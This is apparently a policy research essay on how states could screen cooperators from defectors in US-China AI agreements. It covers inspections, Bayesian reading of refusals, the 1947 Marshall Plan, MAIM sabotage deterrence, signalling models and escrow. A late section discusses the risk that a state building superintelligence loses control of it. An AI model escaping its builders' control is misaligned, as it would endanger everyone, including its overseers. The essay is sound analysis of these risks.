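The neutron detector worked because it revealed one fact about a missile and little else. Several proposals for AI have the same aim. Harack and colleagues suggest putting simple measuring devices in each data centre and building a separate data centre that both sides have examined and trust. Computers in the separate centre would process the confidential records and release only the finding each side needs, such as whether a training run stayed below the cap.

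If such a system cut the cooperator's burden from 9 to 5, an offer of 10 would give it a net gain of 5, and it would join. The added privacy would not protect the defector if the system still exposed forbidden runs. With the same burden of 5, the defector would stay out as long as q was above 0.28.

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that AI can have an equivalent of the neutron detector. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that experts on both sides can check against known standards, but nobody has a comparable way to show that an AI system will not do something harmful. This is a serious objection to agreements about how safe a model must be. It is less serious for a limit on computing power, which inspectors can check against the number of chips and the electricity those chips use.

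Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. A device designed by the United States might send Chinese secrets back to it, and China could suspect this even if it were false. Each side could examine the designs and take apart randomly chosen devices, but that would require time and skilled people.

A neutral organisation could do the inspecting and report only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman note that both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that their rival had not infiltrated it. States would find that hard to believe after the CIA used inspection teams in Iraq for spying. How much a state fears inspection therefore depends partly on the leader's own behaviour, and using inspectors as spies makes every later offer harder to accept.

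AI may also undermine protections that seem adequate today. War on the Rocks points out that better AI analysis would help inspectors spot violations but also help them infer secrets from records that once looked harmless. A state that hands over ten years of power readings cannot be sure what its rival could later learn from them.

The US and Chinese governments are still far from testing any of this on each other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explored in November what the two countries might verify together. But in mid-November even the much simpler system for warning each other of AI incidents was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Messages still went mostly through direct contact between senior officials.

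### Willingness to be inspected as a test

A state that doesn't plan to cheat may still refuse inspection, because almost every state has something to hide. Britain, for example, hid that its stores were empty, and Saddam Hussein hid where he slept. A request for inspection therefore works best as a screen when the inspection would reveal cheating and little else.

Agreeing to inspections can be just as misleading. A defector with a hidden site can welcome inspectors to every data centre it has declared. It may even press for stricter checks there, since these would burden honest states without exposing the hidden site. Its willingness is informative only if inspectors could also visit the places where it would cheat.

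A leader could learn more by offering a choice of inspections that are equally good at finding violations but expose different secrets. A cooperator that will not let foreigners into a military data centre might agree to sealed measuring devices, or to moving its large training runs to a civilian site. A defector has to object to every version that would catch it. A state might refuse one method to protect its secrets, but secrecy would be a less convincing explanation if the state rejected several quite different methods and proposed no workable alternative.

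The leader should also ask whether it would accept the same inspection at home. American officials pressed the Soviet Union to accept searches anywhere and at any time, then decided that the United States could not allow them either. Their decision suggests that a state can refuse such searches without acting in bad faith.

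## What acceptance and refusal reveal

A leader whose offer is refused must decide how much to revise its view of the other state. In the running example, it could be certain that the other state is a defector, because an offer of 10 with good inspections attracts every cooperator and no defector. Real governments misjudge offers and disagree internally, so some cooperators refuse and some defectors accept.

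### Updating a belief from an answer

Suppose the leader thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is a defector, and expects defectors to refuse its offer 80% of the time and cooperators 10% of the time. Among 100 such rivals, 30 would be defectors, of whom 24 would refuse, and 70 would be cooperators, of whom 7 would refuse. Defectors would account for 24 of the 31 refusals, so a refusal should raise the leader's estimate from 30% to 77%. Defectors would account for only 6 of the 69 acceptances, so an acceptance should lower it to 9%.

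This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. With D for defector, C for cooperator and R for refusal, it is:

P(D | R) = P(R | D) × P(D) / [P(R | D) × P(D) + P(R | C) × P(C)]

The bar means "given", so P(R | D) is the chance that a defector refuses.

Now suppose the offer frightens cooperators, perhaps because inspectors would see military secrets, and 60% of them refuse. The 24 defectors who refuse are now among 42 cooperators doing the same, and a refusal raises the estimate only to 36%. Acceptance becomes less reassuring too:

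| Offer | Defectors who refuse | Cooperators who refuse | Chance of a defector after refusal | Chance of a defector after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe for cooperators | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| Frightening to cooperators | 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| Unacceptable to most states | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |

A refusal is strong evidence that a state is a defector only if cooperators can safely accept. Making the offer harsher for defectors doesn't strengthen that evidence much. Even if every defector refused the frightening offer, a refusal would raise the estimated probability that the state is a defector only to 42%, although an acceptance would then prove that it was a cooperator.

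The leader often doesn't know how its offer looks to the other state. If it thinks the offer is equally likely to seem safe or frightening, a refusal should raise its estimated chance of defection to about 49%. The refusal should also raise the chance that the offer seemed frightening from 50% to 68%. Governments tend to forget this second change and treat a refusal as evidence only about the other state.

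By Bayes' rule, if a refusal makes a state look more like a defector, an acceptance has to make it look less like one. Officials therefore make a common mistake when they treat a refusal as proof of hostility and an acceptance as a trick. An official who does this has already decided that the state is hostile and will learn nothing from the offer.

### Innocent refusals and guilty acceptances

Cooperators have many reasons to refuse. Gorbachev could doubt Reagan's promise to share missile defences without wanting a war, and Argentina could resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unequal without wanting a bomb. China's reluctance to buy H200 chips probably had more to do with building its own chip industry than with any plan to break an agreement.

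Some governments refuse even to negotiate because they fear looking weak. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, explains that a government that seems eager for arms control invites its rival to demand concessions elsewhere. A Russian official who wanted new nuclear limits would face colleagues who preferred to save them for bargaining over Ukraine. An American president who reached a deal would probably face a faction in Congress that thought any concession was too much. Weisiger adds that the more Washington stresses the importance of its hotline to Beijing, the more China can show resolve by not answering.

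A defector may accept in order to get chips, avoid suspicion, or learn from a joint project and obstruct it from inside. When a state accepts, the leader should therefore ask what that state could gain on the first day, before anyone has checked its conduct.

### Offers made to be refused

Sometimes the leader wants a refusal so that it can go ahead alone and blame the other side. Truman's administration, for example, kept the Baruch Plan talks going partly for propaganda after losing hope of agreement. If the leader chooses terms that cooperators reject as often as defectors do, a refusal should leave the leader's estimate at 30%.

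The officials who wrote such an offer know this, but their allies, legislature and voters may not. They see a generous proposal and an angry reply, and may conclude that the other state is hostile. A few years later, officials who had no part in writing the offer may believe it too.

Outsiders can look for signs of bad faith, such as a leader that has planned for a refusal but not for an acceptance, or terms that demand something the leader knows the other state values far more than the benefit. Both signs were present in the summer of 1947.

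### The Marshall Plan invitation

On 5 June 1947 the US secretary of state, George Marshall, suggested that the United States would help pay for Europe's recovery from the war if the Europeans drew up a joint programme. He did not exclude the Soviet Union. The British and French foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Georges Bidault, invited their Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, to Paris to discuss a reply.

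The State Department's *Summary of Discussion on Problems of Relief, Rehabilitation and Reconstruction of Europe* records that American officials had already agreed on 28 May that Eastern European countries could take part if they stopped orienting their economies almost exclusively towards the Soviet Union. Will Clayton, the under secretary for economic affairs, thought Western Europe could recover without Eastern Europe. He also opposed running the programme through a United Nations commission, because the Soviet Union was a member and would block anything useful.

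The hosts hoped that Molotov would stay away. *The Ambassador in France (Caffery) to the Secretary of State* (1947), a cable sent from Paris on 18 June, reports the British view that it might be best if the Russians refused. *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky 1994), two studies based on Soviet archives, notes that Bevin and Bidault each told Caffery the same thing. They wanted to avoid months of haggling while Western Europe's economies declined. But Congress would pay only for an all-European plan, and openly barring Moscow could have caused a political crisis in France and Italy, which had large Communist parties.

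The Soviet Union would not have received much aid by accepting. On 26 June Clayton told Bevin that Moscow's position on European recovery would have to change radically before Americans approved credits for it, according to *Summary of Third Meeting of Under Secretary Clayton and Ambassador* (1947). Clayton thought the Soviet Union had little claim to short-term help because it did not need food, fuel or fibre, and he assured Bevin that the United States would support Britain in going ahead with the others. In the running example's terms, the Soviet Union faced a low A and a very high k, so it would have refused whether it was a cooperator or a defector.

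### How Moscow decided

Moscow nevertheless took the invitation seriously. On 22 June Molotov told the Soviet ambassadors in Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia to encourage those governments to take part. The Soviet economist Evgenii Varga advised that the United States needed to lend abroad to avoid a depression at home, which implied that it might lend without harsh conditions. Molotov arrived in Paris with more than 100 staff, far more than he needed if he only planned to refuse.

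The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Nikolai Novikov, suspected that the Marshall Plan would create an anti-Soviet bloc. He still recommended attending the talks, partly because helping to design the programme would let the Soviets hinder that bloc. Moscow therefore accepted the invitation partly to cause the obstruction that Clayton feared.

Molotov had instructions to find out how much aid was available and to reject conditions that limited any country's sovereignty. Under the Soviet approach, each country would list its own needs and the Americans would pay. Britain and France wanted a joint programme that reviewed each country's resources and coordinated its plans. The Soviet leaders believed this would pull Eastern Europe back into the Western economy. They also wanted reparations from Germany, which the joint programme might put at risk.

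On 30 June Molotov received a cable based on reports from Soviet spies in London. It described an Anglo-American agreement to run the programme through central committees and to oppose reparations from current German production. The cable was accurate, and it suggested that the hosts had settled the main questions before he arrived. Molotov denounced the plan and left in early July.

Czechoslovakia had already agreed to attend the larger conference that followed. On 9 July Stalin told a Czechoslovak delegation that the Western powers were using credits as a pretext to isolate the Soviet Union, and that friendship with Moscow depended on withdrawing, according to the minutes that Kaplan and Mastný present in *Stalin, Czechoslovakia, and the Marshall Plan*. The foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, pointed out that his country relied on the West for 60–80% of its raw materials. The Czechoslovak government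 withdrew the next day. Its refusal was evidence of Stalin's power over Prague rather than of Czechoslovakia's own intentions.

### What historians think the refusal showed

Walter Bedell Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow, told Washington that the Soviet Union had in effect declared war over who would control Europe. Early historians of the Marshall Plan mostly agreed that the Soviet refusal to join showed the country to be an aggressor whose plans had failed. Later critics of American policy thought the Soviet Union, as a non-capitalist state, was simply avoiding absorption into a capitalist economy.

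Parrish concludes from the archives that Stalin rejected the Marshall Plan mainly because he feared American economic power. On this account, Stalin still hoped for a limited understanding with the West until the plan led him to give up that hope. Narinsky thinks the Western terms made Soviet acceptance doubtful from the start, but also calls the Soviet walkout a serious diplomatic blunder because it gave the plan's organisers what they wanted.

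In *The tragedy of American diplomacy* (2005), Cox and Kennedy-Pipe put more of the blame on Washington, arguing that the United States never sincerely intended to include the Soviet Union and that the Marshall Plan threatened Soviet security by drawing Eastern Europe towards the West. Trachtenberg (2005), in *The Marshall Plan as Tragedy*, replies that American policy was mainly defensive and concentrated on Western Europe. He accepts that Moscow wanted cooperation, but only if that meant unconditional aid, which rivals seldom give each other.

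The refusal alone cannot settle this argument. Suppose an observer in 1947 thought there was a 30% chance that Stalin planned to take over Western Europe. The chance that Stalin would refuse these terms might have been 95% if he had such a plan, and 90% if he wanted only to keep Eastern Europe. The refusal should then have raised the observer's estimate to just 31%. It was good evidence that Stalin valued control of Eastern Europe more than American credits, but it barely helped to show what he planned for the rest of the continent.

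An offer of aid without conditions would not have been a better test, because Stalin would have taken the money whether he wanted only to keep control of the East or also to expand into Western Europe. A more useful offer would have asked him to give up something that threatened Western Europe but did little to protect Soviet control in the East, such as Moscow's direction of the French and Italian Communist parties. Compliance would have been hard to verify, though.

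Soviet conduct after the refusal is also ambiguous. Communists took full control of Hungary and Czechoslovakia by the end of 1948, and violent strikes broke out in France and Italy. Parrish sees this as largely a reaction to the plan, whereas Trachtenberg thinks the events of 1947 followed naturally from earlier ones. If Parrish is right, the offer that was supposed to test the Soviet Union also changed how it behaved.

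The US Policy Planning Staff's *Résumé of World Situation*, written later in 1947, judged that Moscow did not want war in the foreseeable future. It explained Moscow's tightening grip on Eastern Europe as a response to the Communists' setbacks in the West, which the prospect of American aid had helped cause.

### What to do about a refuser

The other states can go ahead without the refuser, as Western Europe did in 1947, even if they don't know its type. They can also let it join later, as the Anglo-American terms allowed other countries to do.

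Going ahead without a state that refuses to join works well for shared medical AI or safety research, where members benefit whatever that state does. It works less well for a cap on AI training, because the refuser can catch up while the members hold back. The members could agree in advance to raise their cap if the refuser passes it. They should also expect the refuser to wonder whether the group is aimed at it, as Russia did when NATO expanded.

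Excluding a state that refuses the agreement from trade makes sense only if it is likely enough to be a defector. Suppose excluding a defector gains the members 3, by slowing its programme, and excluding a cooperator loses them 2, by turning a possible partner into a rival. The members should then exclude the state if the chance that it is a defector is above 40%. That chance is 77% if the state refused the safe offer, which would justify exclusion, but 36% if it refused the frightening one, which would not.

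Members can reduce the harm from misjudging a state that refuses to join by withholding only what would help a defector race ahead in AI, such as advanced chips, and continuing ordinary trade. Broad exclusion may also push a state towards another supplier. For example, when Stalin made Czechoslovakia give up the chance of Marshall aid, he offered it 200,000 tonnes of wheat and promised to buy its industrial goods. Heavy punishment for refusing also encourages defectors to join and hide their plans.

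When the leader suspects that a state refused out of fear, the best response is usually to make the offer safer, for example by replacing foreign inspectors with sealed measuring devices. Simply adding more chips rewards the state for holding out and may also attract defectors.

Suppose that after the other state refuses the frightening offer, the leader estimates a 36% chance that it is a defector. The leader then removes the frightening term. If cooperators refuse the new offer 10% of the time and defectors 80%, another refusal raises the estimate to 82%, while an acceptance lowers it to 11%. These figures assume that earlier refusals have not hardened either side's position. Making a new offer also takes time, which the leader may not have if the other state is racing.

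### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most drastic response is to threaten to sabotage the refuser's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that such threats will arise anyway, because no great power would let a rival gain control over it by building superintelligence first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because it expects retaliation. Under MAIM, the expectation that a rival will attack an AI project before it succeeds is supposed to discourage states from racing.

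A state could start with cyberattacks on training runs and move on to covert damage to data centres, then to missile strikes. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims about a case in which the United States leads:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70% likely).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
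- If it does, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these figures, which are Delaney's personal estimates, gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. The result shows how quickly a threat becomes doubtful when it depends on several governments acting as predicted. Because the threat in this case targets the leading state, a state that threatens to sabotage refusers must expect rivals to threaten it too if it accepts no limits of its own.

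MAIM seems to have an advantage over screening, because a state can respond to what its rival is building without knowing why. But the state has to detect the danger early enough to act, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that it may not. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm can matter as much, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. Progress may also come in a burst, or in several laboratories at once. Spying closely enough to track that progress could provoke a crisis, because the same information would help the spying state catch up.

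A government could therefore miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which China buys chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes the purchase for the start of a race to superintelligence. Such errors could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival's project is close to the danger point, and that analysts would raise the alarm for 80% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a government that attacked at every alarm would hit a harmless project about 70% of the time, and it would still miss 20% of the dangerous ones.

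Delaney is more optimistic about the timing and expects the transition to superintelligence to take months or years, which would probably give China time to notice. Delaney also thinks a threat can work without a clear red line. Russia does not know exactly which flight into NATO airspace would get one of its jets shot down, but the possibility still makes it more cautious. A state could also begin with small attacks to show where its limits are. These points make MAIM more plausible as a way to slow a race. They do less to address the risk of false alarms, because a government that has done nothing unusual may not understand the purpose of a small attack and may retaliate.

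The threat of sabotage also requires AI projects to be somewhat insecure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that security would have to keep out terrorists and other non-state groups while letting rival governments see and sabotage the work. A government that feared sabotage would have strong reasons to improve its security, move its data centres underground or spread its training across many sites, all of which would make its progress harder to see.

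A state that has refused inspections is harder to judge, so an alarm about it is more likely to be wrong. But if the state believes its rivals might attack, it has a new reason to admit some inspectors, because an unexplained data centre could become a target.

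## Why screening fails when military stakes are high

Governments would threaten to attack each other's data centres only if they expected the winner of an AI race to gain an enormous amount. The running example has mostly put the prize from undetected cheating, G, at 20, which is twice the value of the access on offer. A decisive strategic advantage could be worth far more, and a simple argument suggests that no offer could then keep a defector out:

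1. A defector joins in bad faith if it expects to gain more by joining and cheating than by refusing.
2. If the prize is large enough, cheating pays despite any penalty and any chance of detection that other states can realistically arrange.
3. Refusing does not become attractive at the same rate, either because an open race is harder to win or because other states punish those that refuse.
4. The defector therefore joins, as a cooperator would, and its answer reveals nothing.

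The argument depends most on the third premise, which holds in some situations and not in others.

### Raising the prize

With an offer of 10 and a penalty of 40, the chance of detection, q, has to be above (G − 2)/(G + 40) to keep the defector out, as long as refusing is worth 8 to it. The middle column shows how quickly that figure climbs:

| Prize (G) | q needed if refusing is worth 8 | q needed if an open race also wins 40% of the prize |
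|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

Nobody has shown that chip records, satellites and whistleblowers could together expose 98% of secret projects. The leader could raise the penalty instead, but with a q of 0.30, it would need a penalty of 460 for a prize of 200, and 4,660 for a prize of 2,000. A penalty also hurts a state only if the others catch it before it wins, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage can ignore their sanctions.

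The middle column holds the value of refusing at 8 even as a bigger prize makes cheating more attractive. But a state that refuses can race openly for the same prize. If the defector would have a 40% chance of winning an open race, refusing is worth 8 + 0.4G, and the last figure falls from 0.98 to 0.59.

That figure never rises above 0.60, however large the prize. A defector that cares almost only about the prize compares its chance of winning in secret, 1 − q, with its 40% chance of winning openly. A rival far behind, with a 10% chance in an open race, would join and cheat unless q was above about 0.90. A state with a 70% chance would refuse once q was above about 0.30. When the stakes are large, the states that are behind are therefore the hardest to screen out, because they have the most to gain from secrecy.

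A secret project may also be weaker than an open one, since it has to stay small to stay hidden. If an undetected project won only half the time, a 20% chance of detection would be enough to make a defector refuse if it had a 40% chance of winning an open race.

Large stakes can also drive cooperators away. The cooperator in the example gains only 4 by joining. If another member could cheat, win and dominate the cooperator, causing it a loss of 2,000, the cooperator would refuse to join an agreement that raised the chance of this by more than 0.2 percentage points.

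### Punishing refusal

A defector with good odds in an open race stays out of the agreement only if other states let it race. They may not allow this if they think the winner will dominate them.

If the prize is again 20 and the leader responds to any refusal with sanctions or sabotage that cost the other state 10, the defector's outside option drops from 8 to −2. It therefore always joins, as it did under the threats in MIRI's draft treaty, and then cheats if q is below 0.33. With a prize of 2,000, it would cheat unless q was above 0.98. If the leader would stop the defector from racing, its odds of winning an open race no longer matter.

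In principle, the leader could restore the screen by cutting the access it offers to less than 2. But it would then be demanding that states stop training, under threat and for almost nothing in return. That is an ultimatum, and a frightened state might respond by preparing for war. A leader that fears being dominated must therefore either leave refusers alone, in which case they may win the race, or punish them, which gives defectors good reason to join the agreement and hide their defection.

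### Patell and Guest's proof

In Patell and Guest's model, the hidden type belongs to the state with the lead. The game has three steps:

1. Chance makes the leading state restrained or aggressive, and only that state knows which. It then chooses how strong a signal of restraint, m, to send.
2. The rival sees the signal and either starts a preventive war, which ends the game, or waits.
3. If the rival waits, the leading state gets a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival.

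One kind of signal is "tying hands", a pledge that costs the leading state m only if it breaks its word. The payoffs are then:

| Outcome | Restrained leading state | Aggressive leading state | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −c | −c | −c |
| The leading state uses its advantage | −m | V − m | −V_B |
| The leading state holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here c is what each side loses in a war, V is what an aggressive state gains from domination, and V_B is what the rival loses if it is dominated. Patell and Guest assume that V_B is larger than c, so the rival would rather fight than be dominated by an aggressive state.

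The types cannot separate. If a restrained state pledged and an aggressive one did not, the rival would trust any state that pledged and attack any state that did not, so the aggressive state would get −c. By pledging, it could avoid the war and later take the higher of V − m and 0. It would then get at least 0, which is better than −c, so it would pledge as well.

"Sunk costs", which the leading state pays whatever it does later, fail for a different reason. Say war costs 10 and an aggressive state would gain 50 from domination. A restrained state would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it avoids the war and keeps its chance to dominate. The aggressive state would therefore match any payment that the restrained state would make. Payments that both types would have to keep making, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fail in the same way.

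This result bears on an old dispute in international relations, which Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Some scholars think states must assume the worst about each other, while others think a benign state can always find a gesture costly enough to be credible but small enough to risk. In Patell and Guest's model, no sunk cost meets both conditions.

The exception is an aggressive state that would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, because it fears its rival will eventually build equally powerful AI. The types can separate if r, the loss this state expects from holding back, is at least c and the stake m is at least V + c. With the same numbers, an aggressive state that expected to lose 15 by holding back could fight now for −10, pledge and hold back for −15, or pledge 70 and break its word for 50 − 70 = −20. It would choose to fight.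 A restrained state would pledge the 70 and keep its word, so it would never forfeit the stake.

The exception also applies to a deposit that the leading state gets back if it complies. It does not apply to sunk costs, because a cost already paid does not make domination less attractive later. Probably few governments fear losing their lead enough for the exception to apply to them.

### What carries over to screening

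In the chip example, the leader makes an offer and its rival has the hidden type. But joining an agreement can work much like pledging, and the leader's punishment for refusal can work much like the preventive war. War costs both types c, so their outside options are equal, and no amount of access could then separate a cooperator from a defector. The loss r then has the same effect as a membership term that burdens a defector more than a cooperator.

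The results on sunk costs also apply here. A leader might ask for an expensive gesture at entry, such as scrapping old chips. If the gesture costs both types the same and doesn't make later cheating harder, a defector seeking a very large prize will still pay.

A leader that makes an offer does have one advantage, because it can decide in advance to leave refusers alone or respond mildly. This gives defectors less reason to hide than they have in Patell and Guest's model, where the rival attacks any state that fails to pledge.

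Patell and Guest's original question also matters for the offer. A cooperator will not give up its own programme in exchange for chips if it expects the leader to dominate it eventually. The leader therefore has to show that it is restrained before it can learn much from the rival's answer to the offer.

### Growing power and changing governments

Patell and Guest describe two further problems. One is that a promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A stake of 60 deters a state from seizing a gain of 50. But if the stake is a fixed sum of money and AI then makes that state's economy ten times larger, losing it might hurt only as much as a stake of 6 would have before.

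Concern for reputation also restrains a dominant state less. Governments usually keep promises partly because other states could retaliate later, but a dominant state has less to fear from retaliation. Its voters may not mind a broken promise to a foreign adversary if the state gains from it. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue more generally that power makes a state's threats more credible and its assurances less credible, and that powerful states therefore need a reputation for restraint.

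Members' temptation to cheat also grows after they sign an agreement. If the prize rises from 20 to 200, the chance of detection, q, needed to keep a defector compliant rises from 0.33 to 0.83. Some former cooperators may also cheat. A government that valued the prize only 5% as much as a defector does would comply at a prize of 20 as long as q was above about 0.02. If the prize rose to 2,000, it would cheat unless q was above 0.71.

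Screening can also fail because governments change. If domination would be ten times as bad as war for a rival, the rival can accept at most a 10% chance that a restrained state turns aggressive. A 2% chance each year adds up to 6% over three years, which is within that limit, but 18% over ten years, which exceeds it. A leader who sincerely wanted only security might also want more once domination became easy.

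Some of the measures that Patell and Guest suggest would make it harder for a new government to act alone. For example, the US Congress could require its consent for a first strike, or close loopholes that let a president delay telling it about covert action. They doubt that any one measure would be enough, but several together might reassure a rival that did not already assume the worst.

### Doubts about a decisive advantage

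A rival may well not be convinced that it faces American domination. Patell and Guest point out that it could doubt whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether the United States would use it to dominate others. If the rival gave each of these a 50% chance, it would put the chance of domination at 12.5%, just above the 10% at which it attacks. If American measures lowered only the last estimate, to 30%, the total would fall to 7.5% and the rival would wait.

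There are good reasons for doubt. Besides Fearon's argument that a nuclear power could find countermeasures, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention the view that spies would soon copy whatever gave the winner its lead. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, but think either might take that risk if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

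According to Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if the state's military power grew too quickly for others to keep up or intervene, and if the state could defeat nuclear retaliation. People who expect such an advantage tend to expect very fast growth. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

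Uncertainty does more to prevent a war than to keep defectors out. In the model above, a rival that saw only a 5% chance of domination would not attack. But a defector that saw a 5% chance of winning a prize worth 2,000 would value that chance at 100, and inspectors would need a 70% chance of catching it. A q of 0.30 would be enough again only if the defector put its chance of winning at about 1% or less.

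### Escrow

In an escrow, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. This could make penalties larger and harder to escape, because the owner has already handed over what it would lose.

Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the deposit and keeping them in a third country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The United States could still use the chips remotely for ordinary work, so no one would have to decide when to return the deposit. If the United States got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until the day after to attack.

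The size of the deposit is a harder problem. A sum that seems huge today could be trivial to a country with powerful AI, so Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. But the threat of losing artefacts seems unlikely to deter a government that is close to ruling the world.

An aggressive state might also take its deposit back by force. The third party could reduce that risk by destroying the deposit at the first sign of an attack, so the aggressor would have to strike two targets at once.

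In an AI agreement, deposits of this kind would increase the defector's penalty, P, but cooperators would have to make them too. With a penalty of 40, the cooperator could tolerate a 10% chance of a false accusation. A prize of 200 requires a penalty of 460, and the cooperator then refuses to join if that chance is above 0.9%. With a penalty of 4,660, it refuses if the chance is above 0.09%. Escrow therefore works only if inspectors almost never accuse an innocent state.

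### Removing the capability

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes domination very difficult or impossible, not just expensive. In the example, such a step would reduce the prize, G. Cutting G from 2,000 to 20 lowers the required chance of detection from 0.98 to 0.30 without raising the penalty, so it avoids an increase that might frighten cooperators.

A state could promise to build only AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuse to help with an attack even when their operators ask. Developers cannot yet reliably make AI systems refuse. A rival would also have to inspect the systems it knew about and find out whether the state had others in secret. Even a system that met these conditions could make scientific discoveries that people then turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the same restrictions.

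Another option is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an attack on its owner. Its owner could try to trigger it by faking an attack, and an enemy could try to keep it from detecting a real one. A weapon that switches itself off outside a certain area would be simpler, since it only has to detect its own location. But such weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the arsenal.

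With these guarantees, states have to verify compliance rather than judge each other's intentions. That may be progress, because inspectors can at least look for a weapon. States that can verify the guarantees well enough would need screening much less, because a defector could do less harm.

### Limited conflict as a source of assurance

In Patell and Guest's model, the rival can only attack or do nothing. *Putting Yourself Out There* (Schram and Yoder, 2025) gives a threatened state more choices. A rising state knows how closely its aims match those of a declining state, but the declining state does not. The rising state first decides how much to challenge the existing order, and a bigger challenge causes a bigger shift in power. The declining state sees the challenge and can ignore it, go to war, or do something in between, which Schram and Yoder call "hassling".

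In this model, the possibility of hassling prevents war and lets the rising state reveal its aims, because a state that holds back when it could have pushed further gives credible evidence that it wants less. Schram and Yoder conclude that fear of hidden intentions need not cause as many mistaken preventive wars as some theories predict.

The chip example suggests how this could help a screen. With an offer of 10, the defector gets 8 by refusing and 6 by complying, so the leader can punish refusal by up to 2 without persuading it to join. If the leader offered 7, complying would be worth 3, and it could punish refusal by up to 5. The leader could then slow a refuser's programme with mild sanctions or small cyberattacks and still learn something from the refusal.

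Whether this would work for AI depends on how quickly power shifts and how much other states can see. In Schram and Yoder's model, the declining state sees the challenge in time to choose a measured response. A leading state that discovered a rival's secret training run a week before it finished might feel it had to choose between war and surrender. If the prize is very large, even a punishment of 5 would do little to stop a state that preferred to race.

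### If the winner loses control

All these replies assume that the winner would control the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that if this control is uncertain, the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. An AI powerful enough to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it. It could give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when people would be most likely to lose control of it. A race would also leave less time for safety work.

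Katzke and Futerman add that even a controlled AI would give the few people running it enormous power at home. This should worry a democracy, but perhaps not a dictator who expects to be one of them. They also assume that states want survival and security instead of expansion, which excludes many of the states that screening is meant to detect. But the danger of losing control of an AI applies to expansionist states as much as to those seeking security.

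*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this danger formally. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of being first, but if a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates vary widely. A safe win is worth 1, and in a catastrophe both states lose C, which can be much larger than 1.

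For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Both race if C is below | Each pauses, whatever the other does, if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, outcome fairly predictable | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, outcome less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit, outcome fairly predictable | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. A government that thought a catastrophe would kill everyone would presumably put C far above 9, so it would pause even if its rival raced.

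The result is less reassuring when one state is behind. Suppose the outcome is fairly predictable, the winner takes all, and the leading state would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races. A state that accepts a leader's chips in return for a joint pause is often the trailing state.

These results also depend on what governments believe. If a state thought the chance of catastrophe was 1% instead of 15% but expected the same gain in speed from racing, the lower threshold in the first row would rise from 1.6 to about 38. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know C, though they suggest studying what happens when the states' beliefs differ. They also argue that concern is rising, citing expert statements, polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023.

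Fear of losing control does not by itself make an offer a better screen. With a 15% chance of catastrophe, a prize of 2,000 would have an expected value of zero if the catastrophe meant a loss of about 11,300. The defector would then have no reason to cheat or to race openly. It would join and comply like a cooperator, so the offer would not reveal its aims.

### When catastrophe does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It models a winner-takes-all race in which the severity of a potential disaster does not affect when a state deploys its AI, because waiting does not make the disaster less likely.

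The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits survives. A first strike then makes sense only if victory is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it does not, and I is a fixed loss from acting. With I = 1 and π = 0.5, victory has to be worth more than 12 if the damage is 10, and more than 102 if it is 100. Greater potential damage therefore makes states more cautious in a nuclear standoff, but not in the paper's AI race.

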